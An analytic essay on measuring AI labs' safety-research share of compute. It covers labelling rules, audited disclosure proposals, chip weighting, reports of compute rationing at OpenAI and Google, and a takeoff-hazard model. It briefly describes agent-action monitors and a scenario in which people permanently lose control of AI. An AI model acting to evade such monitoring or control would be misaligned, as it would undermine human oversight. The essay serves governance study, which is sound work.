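A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a lab uses 6,000 of its 100,000 research chips for safety, and then 50,000 more chips arrive for a big training run. Safety's share drops from 6 to 4 percent, though the safety team still has the same number of chips. By Denain and Wu's figures, final training runs take only about 10 to 23 percent of research compute spending over a year, but a run could take a much larger share while it is under way.

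### Which jobs get the safety label

EconoTimes gives the 6 percent without the labelling rule behind it, and that rule could easily matter more than the choice of week. For example, the figure could depend on whether monitoring counts as safety work. 凤凰网 describes an Anthropic system that checks what AI agents are about to do and blocks dangerous actions. In August 2026 it checked more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about 0.002 percent of them. A second system reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and passes about 50 to human reviewers.

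If monitoring added a fifth to the compute used by AI-driven research, the proportion in Constantin's headline about OpenAI's monitoring, it would use about 2.4 percent of research compute. If Anthropic's 6 percent already included monitoring, the share without it would be 3.6 percent. Otherwise, the share with monitoring would be 8.4 percent.

A lab can use its own models to label thousands of jobs, which would be slow by hand. To measure how much of its research Claude does, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.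 To turn this share of work into a share of compute, a lab would have to weight each task by its GPU-hours, since one training run can use more compute than thousands of small experiments.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a rule for laws or voluntary commitments that limit capability research. They want a definition that experts would largely agree on and that would still slow AI progress if companies relabelled their work to get around it. They prefer a narrower definition than counting everything a lab does as capability work, although that would meet both tests. The narrower one lets labs spend the remaining compute on safety and serve outside users, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do.

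In doubtful cases, the proposal favors counting harmless work as capability research over missing work that speeds up AI. It gives little weight to how the rule treats jobs that use little compute. If officials find the line too hard to apply, the proposal allows them to drop the exemption for "narrow safety activities".

Like Dean and Larsen's strict rule, this suits a limit on capability research better than a measure of safety research. Without the exemption, the log would show no safety research. A lab could publish a low and a high figure so that readers could choose the one that suits their question. If 4 percent of its research hours went to work that improves only safety and 5 percent to work that improves both safety and capability, the figures would be 4 and 9 percent.

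### Dean and Larsen's procedure

Dean and Larsen's plan has four steps: logging, classification, disclosure and an outside audit. They want companies to move compute out of capability research, and roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of runaway AI progress, by a year. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

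#### Logging

The company first records every workload in a database. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, along with details that depend on the kind of job.

| Kind of job | Who ran it | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and any agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account or key | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the data feeds into training |
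| Internal inference | Internal key | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the data feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and the workloads it watches |

The log leaves out transcripts that the company has agreed not to keep. The links between jobs matter because one AI agent can launch hundreds of others. Without those links, an auditor could not trace capability experiments started by an agent working under a safety label.

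Because this log records the chip and the time, an analyst could later assign each job a rental price or a hardware cost. The software on the University of Chicago's cluster, by contrast, doesn't record the chip's model. The analyst still couldn't calculate opportunity cost from Dean and Larsen's table, because it has no column for how long a job waited or which requests the lab turned down.

#### Classification

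The company then uses AI and human judgement to decide which jobs advance capabilities. Under the strict rule described earlier, work that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capability work. Dean and Larsen think the exact wording matters little as long as a lab can't make large capability gains with compute it has labelled as something else. The company also converts hours on different chips into a common unit and estimates how much compute stood idle.

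They give an example of the result, and a second one after the company has moved compute away from capability research.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
| Classifiers that detect misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety research would fall under "other research", a category that covers any research with minimal effect on capabilities. In the "before" column, safety's share depends on what is counted as safety and which total it is divided by. Other research is 4 percent of all compute and 5.9 percent of research compute. Adding the misuse classifiers brings the share to 8 percent of all compute, or 8.6 percent of the compute that was in use.

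The choice of denominator matters even more when a lab changes how it divides its compute. Between the two columns, other research rises less than threefold as a share of all compute, from 4 to 11 percent. Its share of research compute rises more, from 5.9 to 37 percent, because capability research shrinks. If the lab had kept other research at 4 percent of all compute and sent all the freed compute to customers, its share of research compute would still have risen to 17 percent. Anthropic's 6 percent is a share of research compute, so it could rise in the same way without any extra safety work.

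#### Disclosure

The company would then publish its compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its estimated error rate and the ratios it used to convert between chips. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 non-capability projects, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used.

The random draw is a useful check for mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in that category went to capability research, each draw would have a 10 percent chance of landing on a mislabelled project, and the probability of all 30 draws missing would be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. If only 2 percent of the compute were mislabelled, that probability would be 55 percent. Readers would also have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description, so the true odds of detection are lower.

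Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where false statements are penalized. They suggest starting with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires of frontier developers, and moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation later.

#### Verification and error

Finally, an outside auditor checks the disclosure. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) gives the auditor two tasks, confirming that the visible compute went where the company says it did and confirming that the company has no hidden compute. Even a complete inventory of the company's compute could miss research it does with models rented from another firm.

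Public information does little to help the auditor find hidden chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90 percent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If a company left a tenth of its chips out of its disclosure, the disclosed total would still be well within a range that wide.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional audit measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under that pressure. (This figure is unrelated to Anthropic's 6 percent.) An error of that size would hardly affect a check on whether capability research had fallen from 64 to 19 percent of compute, but it would be serious for safety research. If the 6 percent refers to all compute, it is larger than the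 "other research" category in the first example, and a lab could double its reported safety research without doing any more of it.

### Adding up different chips

Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, so adding up its GPU-hours requires deciding how much an hour on each is worth. Epoch AI converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations it can theoretically perform per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, so it counts as about 0.66 of an H100. Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53.

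Converting hours to H100-equivalents changes the totals a good deal. Epoch AI estimates that about 700,000 Trainium2 chips were running at the end of 2025 at an Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic. They had the computing power of about 470,000 H100s. If a safety team used a small number of Trainium2s and the lab's other chips were all H100s, the team's share would fall by up to a third after the conversion.

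Dean and Larsen mention H100-equivalents as one possible common unit. They also mention "quality-adjusted" GPU-hours, which would allow for other differences between chips. Anyone can look up a chip's rated speed, so a company can't easily manipulate it. A quality adjustment could be more accurate, but the company would have more room to choose a favorable one, which is a good reason to require it to publish the ratios.

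A total also depends on whose chips it includes. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Epoch AI estimates that this took roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Anthropic pays for that compute but may not be able to move it to research. Leaving it out would raise safety's share of total compute by about a ninth. Safety's share of research compute would stay the same, which is an advantage of using research compute as the denominator, as Anthropic does.

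### A chip weighting is a price

Let h be the hours a lab runs on each type of chip, s the hours of those that go to safety, and w the weight the lab gives that chip. Then

safety share = Σ(w × s) ÷ Σ(w × h)

where Σ means adding up over all the types of chip. If w is the rent for an hour on each chip, the formula gives safety's share of the rental value. Counting plain GPU-hours sets every weight to 1, as if every chip rented for the same amount. Weighting by rated speed treats rent as proportional to 8-bit operations. A weight of 2.53 for a GB200 means that the lab regards one of its hours as worth 2.53 hours on an H100, which is a relative price even though nobody has mentioned dollars.

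Epoch AI's *chip performance per dollar* divides the total rated performance of all the chips sold in a quarter by their total price, across 24 types of chip. Weighting a lab's GPU-hours by chip speed gives a different safety share than weighting them by chip price only when the chips used for safety offer more or less performance per dollar than the lab's other chips.

Suppose a lab's research fleet has 60,000 H100s and 40,000 GB200s, and its safety teams have 9,000 of the H100s and 1,000 of the GB200s. The rental price of the B200, a chip of the same generation, can be used for the GB200. In SemiAnalysis' composite index, a B200 rented for $3.68 an hour in April 2026 and an H100 for $2.80 in March. In EconoTimes' figures, a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour in November and an H100 for $2.74 in October.

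| Weighting | One GB200-hour, in H100-hours | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 1 | 10.0% |
| Spring rents | 1.31 | 9.2% |
| Rated 8-bit speed | 2.53 | 7.2% |
| Autumn rents | 3.47 | 6.3% |

Between spring and autumn, the safety teams' share of rental value falls by almost a third, even though the allocation of chips has not changed. Some of that fall probably comes from differences in the indexes' methods. Rated speed doesn't change with rental prices, so it is better for following one lab over time, but it would have overstated the market value of new chips in the spring and understated it in the autumn.

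A lab could exploit the choice of unit. If it replaced the safety teams' 1,000 GB200s with 2,000 additional H100s, the teams' share of GPU-hours would rise from 10 to 11 percent, but their share of rated speed would fall from 7.2 to 6.8 percent. Managers could then announce an increase in safety compute even though the safety teams had less computing power.

Analysts outside the labs also need a price when they work from spending to chips. Epoch AI had no figure for Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2024, so it estimated the company's spending at that point, about $3.58 billion a year, and divided by a price per H100-equivalent hour:

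$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 209,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI considers prices from about $1.51 to $2.52 per GPU-hour plausible. That range alone would put the estimate anywhere between 162,000 and 271,000 GPU-hours. Only people who can see the usage log can count GPU-hours without converting from dollars.

### Utilization

Rated speed is what a chip could do if its processors never waited. Utilization is the part of that speed a job actually achieves. (People also use the word for the share of hours in which a chip is busy, as in the BCG figure on idle clusters.) The work a job completes is

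operations completed = GPU-hours × rated speed × utilization

Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. Other jobs can do far worse, often because the processors are waiting for data from memory. Nvidia rates the H100's memory at 3.35 trillion bytes a second. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers set by training, and suppose each takes one byte. To produce one token for one user, the chip has to read all 70 billion bytes, so it can produce about 48 tokens a second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, which makes 6.7 trillion a second, or a third of 1 percent of the rated speed. If the chip answers 32 users at once, one pass through the parameters serves them all, and utilization rises to about 11 percent. (The real figure would be lower, since the chip also has to read each user's conversation.)

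Two chips with the same rated speed can therefore be worth different amounts. Nvidia's H200 has the same 8-bit speed as the H100, and Epoch AI counts each as one H100-equivalent, but the H200's memory is 43 percent faster. The H200 would produce about 69 tokens a second for the single user in the example. A safety team that mostly runs a model through test questions might care more about memory speed than rated speed.

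Chips can also differ in the operations they perform. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* gives the example of FuriosaAI's RNGD chip. It works with tensor contractions, which are more general than the matrix multiplications GPUs perform, and each of its operations does more computation per unit of data. Comparing its rated speed with a GPU's is therefore misleading.

A lab could try to avoid these problems by counting completed operations, but that would penalise teams whose jobs are hard to run efficiently. Suppose safety has 10 percent of a lab's identical chips and runs them at 10 percent of rated speed, while everyone else achieves 30 percent. Safety then completes only 3.6 percent of the lab's operations, though it still keeps 10 percent of the chips from other teams. Neither share is a good measure of how much safety research gets done, because an experiment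 that keeps a chip waiting for memory can be as informative as one that doesn't.

Counting hours lets a lab pad its safety total. A safety job that runs very inefficiently on 5,000 chips is still counted as using all of them, and Dean and Larsen's idle category wouldn't catch it because the chips are in use. An auditor could ask for typical utilization by category, and should at least ask for an explanation if the safety figure is far below that of similar capability experiments.

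### Compute metrics for governments and outsiders

Few people will ever see a lab's usage log, so someone has to decide which summaries to report and to whom. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over AI research and what follows from that. The two that concern compute are how a company distributes it and the capital share of the company's research spending, meaning the part that goes to things like compute instead of staff.

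Chan and colleagues consider both relatively straightforward for companies to track. They suggest that governments collect them confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals, and that outside groups estimate the distribution of compute from public sources. Industry totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide how the most important labs use their compute. If one lab uses 2 percent of a million chips for safety and another uses 12 percent of 500,000, the industry figure is 5.3 percent, more than double the first lab's share and less than half the second's.

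Calculating how a lab distributes its compute requires only a way to weight different chips, but calculating the capital share requires a price in dollars. Suppose a lab uses 600 million GPU-hours for research in a year and pays its research staff $1.5 billion. At $1.70 an hour, the one-year contract price of an H100 in October 2025, compute makes up 40 percent of its research spending. At the March 2026 price of $2.35, the share is 48 percent. An official watching the capital share for signs that AI was replacing researchers would see it rise 8 points in five months because GPU-hours had become more expensive.

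Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. They suspect it may not, because safety is harder to measure. If AI agents doubled what capability teams learn from a GPU-hour but didn't help safety teams, a lab would have to raise safety's share of research compute from 6 to about 11 percent to keep the same ratio of safety to capability progress.

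## Reports of compute rationing inside labs

Usage logs leave out the jobs that managers turned down. Most of what outsiders know about those jobs comes from former researchers, journalists they spoke to, and the companies' replies. These reports matter for pricing compute because a lab that refuses its own staff chips it could rent for $3 an hour may have uses for them worth more than $3. The refusals don't show how much more, and a lab can have other reasons to refuse.

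### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that the company would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. They expected many other teams to contribute, and said the new team's work would add to existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT.

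The announcement doesn't give the number of chips OpenAI had secured or a schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a person familiar with the team's work who said the team never learned how to calculate the 20 percent. The pledge could have meant 20 percent each year, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

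Whichever version the company meant, the base stays at its July 2023 level while the fleet grows. Suppose a lab had 100,000 chips in the first year of such a promise and tripled its fleet every year after that. The table shows the share of the whole fleet that would go to safety work if the lab kept its promise exactly.

| Version of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
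|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 fleet every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 5% of the 2023 fleet every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Even if the fleet only doubled each year, the first version would fall to 2.5 percent by the fourth year. If "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the base would be larger and every percentage higher.

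Delay also makes the promise cheaper. The second and third versions both use 175 million GPU-hours. If the lab bought its 2023 chips new for $30,000 each and uses them to keep its promise, those hours cost about $127 million in the second version and $95 million in the third, under the 0.14 depreciation rule applied to the chips alone. The third version costs a quarter less because the chips are older by then.

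#### What the team received

In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people, days after Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn it had never received anything close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could request extra "flex" compute between budget meetings. Kahn's sources said executives routinely rejected the team's flex requests. The team published one paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but according to one source it lacked the chips for its more ambitious ideas.

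Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of Kahn's sources agreed and said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and staff revolted until Altman returned. They thought the team had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source said instead that the shortage had existed from the start.

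Neither OpenAI nor the two executives Kahn's sources named responded to his questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike in a post on X and wrote that the company needed to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model.

That summer, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. If so, they wanted to know what steps it was taking, and if not, the actual percentage of compute. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered yes, so he did not have to give a percentage. He wrote that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across OpenAI, not a single team. The 2023 announcement partly supports him, since it mentions many teams, but in it OpenAI promised the compute to "superintelligence alignment", which is narrower than safety in general.

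Later descriptions of the pledge dropped the original base for the percentage. NDTV described the promise in Kwon's letter as 20 percent of the company's computing resources over multiple years, which most readers would take to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

OpenAI has until July 2027, when the four years end, to keep the loosest version of its promise, which is 5 percent of its base each year. If that base was 100,000 chips and OpenAI had delivered nothing by early December 2026, it could still make up the full amount by giving safety work about 34,000 chips for the last seven months. That is about 2 percent of the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

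### What a refusal reveals

Suppose a safety team asks for 500 extra chips for a month and the managers say no. If the managers divide chips by value, they thought a chip-hour on the project was worth less than the shadow price, which is the value of a chip-hour in other uses. The refusal shows that the shadow price is above the $3 rent only if they valued the project at $3 or more per chip-hour.

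OpenAI's public promise is some evidence that v was high enough, because a company that commits a fifth of its compute to a problem presumably thinks the work is worth the rent. But the announcement was also meant to recruit staff, and managers may have valued the work less than it implied.

Refusals are also weaker evidence of a high shadow price when teams don't pay for chips. In the invented lab from the section on price theory, the safety team would ask for 26,000 chips if chips were free, and all the teams together would ask for 160,000. If the lab had 142,000 chips, enough to bring the shadow price down to the $3 rent, it would still have to refuse some requests, and the safety team would get 20,000 chips. If it had only 100,000 chips, the shadow price would be $10 and the safety team would get 6,000. In either case, researchers could truthfully tell a journalist that managers kept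 rejecting their requests.

Refusals would be better evidence if the lab charged teams $3 an hour out of fixed budgets. The lab with 142,000 chips would then have no reason to refuse anyone, and the one with 100,000 would have to turn down requests for 42,000. A general pattern of refusals would show that the shadow price was above the price teams paid. Kahn doesn't mention an internal charge for flex compute, so the OpenAI refusals may show only that the shadow price was above zero.

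The rental market gives some independent support for a higher price. H100 rents peaked in early 2024, when the Superalignment team was asking for more chips, so extra capacity would have been slow or expensive for OpenAI to get.

#### A nonprofit with the same queue

Ai2, a nonprofit AI institute, has about 150 researchers and thousands of Nvidia chips. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* reports that at any moment its researchers are requesting two to three times as many GPUs as the institute can supply. The cluster exists to train models for research, so a long queue for chips can form without demand from paying customers.

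The requests weren't a reliable guide to value either. Under Ai2's old system, researchers set the priority of their own jobs, and eventually every job on the cluster was high priority. Some reserved GPUs with jobs that did nothing, to have a machine ready for debugging. Ai2 also retells an older story about a search company that gave dedicated machines only to jobs with high utilization, until its engineers began adding infinite loops to their code to raise it.

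Padding like this can badly distort a price estimate. If free requests in the invented lab were exactly twice the supply, the lab would have 80,000 chips and a shadow price of $13.50. If a quarter of those requests were padding, the true ratio of requests to supply would be 1.5 and the shadow price about $8.90. The safety team would get no chips at $13.50 and about 8,000 at $8.90.

### Priorities, quotas and doubts about a project

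Managers at OpenAI may have refused some requests because the experiments looked unlikely to work, but that probably doesn't explain rejections that several people called routine. Fixed quotas don't explain them well either, since flex compute existed to let teams exceed their quarterly budgets.

Low priority is harder to rule out. If OpenAI's leaders cared less about the team's work than they had said, the value they placed on it (v) was low, and they would have refused the requests even when chips were fairly cheap. Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" fits low priority as well as it fits a high shadow price. Only one source said the shortage began on day one. That account weakens the theory that Sutskever's fall from favour caused the shortage, but it doesn't rule out low priority or a high shadow price.

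The difference affects the dollar figure. If λ was high, the compute the team received cost OpenAI a great deal, even if it was only a modest number of GPU-hours. If v was low and chips were easy to get, the same hours cost little more than the rent. A safety advocate might be unhappy with the company in either case, but would value its contribution quite differently.

If a team's allocation depends on how well its leader argues, chips don't necessarily go where managers would value them most. The last chip-hour each team gets may then be worth $20 in one team and $5 in another, so refusing the second team's request for compute doesn't show what the first team's work is worth.

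### Google's three claimants

Google uses its TPU chips for its products and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, and also rents and sells them to outsiders, including DeepMind's competitor Anthropic. In a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives in May 2026, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni said that "every TPU has three suitors" inside Google. Current and former employees told Bloomberg that Google's chips went mostly to high-priority projects, such as improving its Gemini models.

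Andrew Dai, then at Google, found that Gemini couldn't tell from a photograph who was winning a board game. He concluded that Google wouldn't give him the computing power to work on the problem, so he left to start a company. Dai also said that a large training run in 2024 led Google to pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work as a result.

None of the complaints in the article is specifically about safety research, though one comes close. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, is now chief scientist of Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. He described access to chips as a way to reward people for joining the big training run and punish them for staying out of it. A safety team at Google presumably draws on the same supply of chips as other teams.

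Google told Bloomberg that it had a "rigorous, ongoing process" for sending compute to its top priorities, balancing customers' needs against long-term research. The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips* reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has called frontier compute the company's "first priority". The article notes that Google can still leave individual researchers waiting while putting the frontier first, in a quarter when its cloud revenue grew 82 percent.

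On an earnings call in April 2026, Pichai told analysts that Google allocates compute using long-range planning and a framework based on return on invested capital, MarketBeat reports. Safety research would do badly under a strict version of that framework because it earns no direct return. Managers would have to assign it a value to rank it against a cloud contract, and that value would determine how much compute it got.

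#### A market inside Google Brain

For a time, Google Brain, which Google merged into DeepMind in 2023, gave each researcher credits to spend on chips at an internal price that moved with demand. Anna Goldie, a former researcher there, told Bloomberg that colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

A record of prices in Brain's credits would show when chips were scarce and how much scarcity varied from week to week. But nobody could buy the credits with dollars, so the record alone couldn't show whether an hour on a chip was worth $2 or $20. To find out, someone would need a case where researchers valued a certain number of credits and a certain sum of money equally, perhaps when Google offered them credits and money to stay.

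When Goldie planned to leave Google, it offered her more computing power to stay. She left anyway, and told Bloomberg that her startup, which has raised $335 million, has about as much compute as Google had offered. Google could offer more chips when it risked losing a project's leader, so at least some of its limits were a matter of priority. Goldie also valued the compute less than running her own company, which makes it hard to put a price on the offer.

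Dai could get compute outside Google for work that he thought Google wouldn't support. This implies that chips were worth more inside Google than outside only if startup investors and Google's managers judged the work equally promising, and they could easily have disagreed.

A lab that refuses a request for compute can also lose staff, and no price per GPU-hour includes that loss. *硅谷AI现状*, a Chinese news article from Wallstreetcn, reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in a deal that brought back the researcher Noam Shazeer. It also reports that Google later moved compute away from his team and that he left for OpenAI.

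### Whether chip sales reveal the opportunity cost

Google sells outsiders the same chips its researchers want, so the price those customers pay looks like a good measure of what a TPU-hour costs the company when a safety team uses it, but that price is hard to find out. In October 2025 Google Cloud (2025) announced that Anthropic would have access to up to a million TPUs "worth tens of billions of dollars". If that covered five years' use of all million, the price per TPU-hour could be anywhere from 46 cents, for a total of $20 billion, to $2.05, for $90 billion. In April 2026 Google Cloud (2026) announced a further expansion, which gives Anthropic several gigawatts of TPU capacity from 2027, but didn't state a price.

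*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a SemiAnalysis newsletter (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026), gives a more useful figure of about $35 billion per gigawatt for Google's sales of complete TPU systems, with an operating margin in the low 30s. The October deal involved roughly a kilowatt per chip, or a little more, so a TPU with its share of the system would sell for about $35,000. Spread evenly over five years, that is 80 cents an hour. At a margin of 32 percent, Google's cost is 54 cents an hour. Neither hourly figure includes electricity, the data-centre building or interest.

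The 720,000-hour safety project would therefore cost Google about $575,000 at the sale price and $391,000 at its own cost. The higher figure is right while Google is short of chips, and the lower one if it can have more made whenever it likes. In July 2026 Google's managers still said that demand for AI exceeded the compute available (S&P Global, 2026), which favours the higher figure.

Even that may be too low. The Information's *Google Plans New ‘Frozen’ Chip to Run Its AI Models* reports that the shortage forced Google Cloud to turn down deals with outside customers, and Pichai told analysts that cloud revenue would have been higher if Google had been able to meet demand. As long as Google is turning customers away, the opportunity cost is no lower than the cloud price, at least for chips Google is free to rent out.

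Google's TPU sales put a rough ceiling on the shadow price. If its managers sold chips that DeepMind had asked for, they must have thought DeepMind's use was worth no more than what the customer paid. Google also turned some customers down, which suggests that the chips it kept were worth at least the sale price internally. If both decisions concerned similar chips at the same time, the shadow price would be close to the sale price.

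In practice the decisions didn't coincide. Kan and colleagues estimate that more than a fifth of TPU shipments between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 are going directly to Anthropic, on long contracts that give DeepMind no way to get the chips back. If Google fixed the price of the October 2025 deal at signing, H100 rents were then near their low, so that price is a poor measure of what the same chips were worth to Google in the summer of 2026.

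Google may also have reasons to sell that are unrelated to the price of a chip. Thomas Kurian, the head of its cloud business, has said the sales to Anthropic follow naturally from Google being a platform company. A customer that builds on TPUs may buy other services for years, in which case Google gains more from the sale than the TPU price. Kan and colleagues see the sales as evidence that Google has given up on competing at the frontier. Their newsletter is openly scornful of Google's management, so this is better treated as an opinion than as a measurement of how Google values research.

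### Budgets set in advance

Pricing safety compute at its opportunity cost assumes that a chip used for safety could have gone to someone else. One reader of ChinaTalk, a technology policy newsletter, objected to a guest's suggestion that labs shift chips between research and customers as demand changes. The reader wrote that each research team gets a compute budget in advance and queues enough experiments to use nearly all of it, so labs don't flexibly shift compute between research and inference.

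If that is right, the value of serving customers is the wrong measure of opportunity cost during the budget period. At the invented lab's best split, the last chip in each use is worth $10 an hour. Customer demand then jumps, and the last chip serving customers is worth $18 an hour. A lab that can move chips freely will move them until the last chip in each use is worth $12.67 an hour. A lab with fixed budgets has to wait for the next budget, and until then a chip-hour the safety team gives up can only go to another research team, where it is worth $10. If the team can't give hours away at all, the opportunity cost of a safety experiment is only the next experiment in the team's own queue.

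When managers set the next budget, they must again weigh safety work against serving customers, so the right price is what they expect the computing hours to be worth over the quarter. That price won't reflect sudden peaks in demand, but it will exceed the rental price if managers expect to be short of chips.

Budgets are also less fixed than the objection assumes. OpenAI had its flex compute. Google plans its capacity years ahead, but a source told CNBC that priorities can change with little notice, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Wallstreetcn reports that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes steps in to move compute to projects he considers important. When compute moves mostly to big training runs and favoured projects, a safety team may get fewer hours than it was budgeted. A lab that reports safety compute should therefore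 count the hours the team used.

Ai2's leaders now decide each research effort's share of GPU time in advance, and the scheduler uses those shares to rank jobs as they arrive. Leaders no longer have to judge every request, and researchers can't get more chips by calling every job urgent. If a lab gave safety a fixed share this way, outsiders could at least tell a decision to give safety little compute from a series of individual refusals.

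### Whose testimony reaches the public

The reports come mostly from people who were short of compute, because researchers who have enough rarely quit or contact journalists about it. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both. They described a pattern of refused requests, but outsiders can't check how many GPU-hours the team asked for or which jobs ran instead.

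Some AI startups have been quietly trying to rent out machines they don't need, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* (December 2026). At those companies, the opportunity cost of an hour of safety work may be lower than the rent on the machine.

A lab could put a price on the computing requests it refuses by logging, for each one, the number of GPU-hours, the date, and the least valuable job that ran on those chips instead. Suppose the 500 chips went to a customer who paid $6 per GPU-hour after running costs. If the lab could have turned that customer away, the safety project would have cost it $6 per GPU-hour, or $2.16 million for the month. If the job was another experiment, managers would have to estimate its value, and an auditor could compare their estimates from one quarter to the next.

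## Formal models of what extra safety compute displaces

A log of refused requests would show which job ran in place of each safety experiment. Gan asks the same question about a lab's whole stock of compute, and works out what customers lose when the chips for safety come from serving them or from capability research. He measures the loss in services, now or later, rather than in dollars, so the opportunity cost of an hour of compute depends on which use it is taken from.

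### One lab during a takeoff

The scenario follows one lab through a takeoff period, in which AI goes from automating the work of machine-learning engineers to outperforming the best human experts in every field. The lab starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. If it keeps those shares, the period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent probability that people permanently lose control of AI.

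Gan assumed the starting shares. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which said it was highly uncertain about both figures and offered them only as an illustration.

He tracks danger as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe in a given month if none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

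P = 1 − e^(−H)

A 75 percent probability corresponds to an H of 1.39. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later hazard. Half of the initial learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab learns from studying the models it has in use. The other half has diminishing returns, so doubling safety compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The value customers get is the square root of their compute multiplied by the quality of the models, so the last unit of compute they receive is worth half as much as the average unit. A regulator then sets a service budget, which limits how much of this value customers may lose. In the main case they may lose 11.5 percent of what they would have received during the takeoff. If all the extra safety compute comes from customers, this budget allows safety's share of compute to rise from 5 to 14.8 percent while customers'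 share falls to 35.2 percent. The probability of catastrophe drops from 75 to 57.7 percent.

### Chips from customers and chips from research

If the extra safety compute comes from customers, they get less service for 18 months, but capabilities still advance on the original schedule. If it comes from capability research, customers keep their share, but each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the takeoff by about 3.4 days.

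The delay lowers the hazard by giving researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability arrives, but raises it by exposing the world to each dangerous model for longer. In Gan's main case, the first effect is more than five times the second, and a point of compute taken from research reduces the hazard by 25 percent more than a point taken from customers.

The delay also postpones whatever customers gain when the takeoff ends. The lab then no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its compute. If those chips can serve customers, the customers' share rises to 95 percent. If they can't, perhaps because the lab built them for training, customers get 45 percent.

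The table gives the cost of one more percentage point of safety compute, starting from the 14.8 percent that customers have already paid for. One index unit equals about two and a half weeks of average service during the original takeoff.

| Source of the extra point | Cost in index units | Cost in days of average service | Hazard cut | Hazard cut per index unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 7 | 0.033 | 0.084 |
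| Research, if freed chips can later serve customers | 0.66 | 12 | 0.041 | 0.062 |
| Research, if they can't | 0.37 | 6 | 0.041 | 0.111 |

A regulator should use the last column to choose the source of extra safety compute, because it gives the safety gained for each unit of service lost. Customers are the better source if the freed chips can serve them later, and research is the better source otherwise.

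#### The break-even point

In practice, a lab might be able to turn over only some of its research chips to customers. The larger the share of compute that customers could use once the takeoff ends, the more they lose from each day of delay. Gan finds that taking safety compute from research causes the smaller loss if this share is below 63.5 percent.

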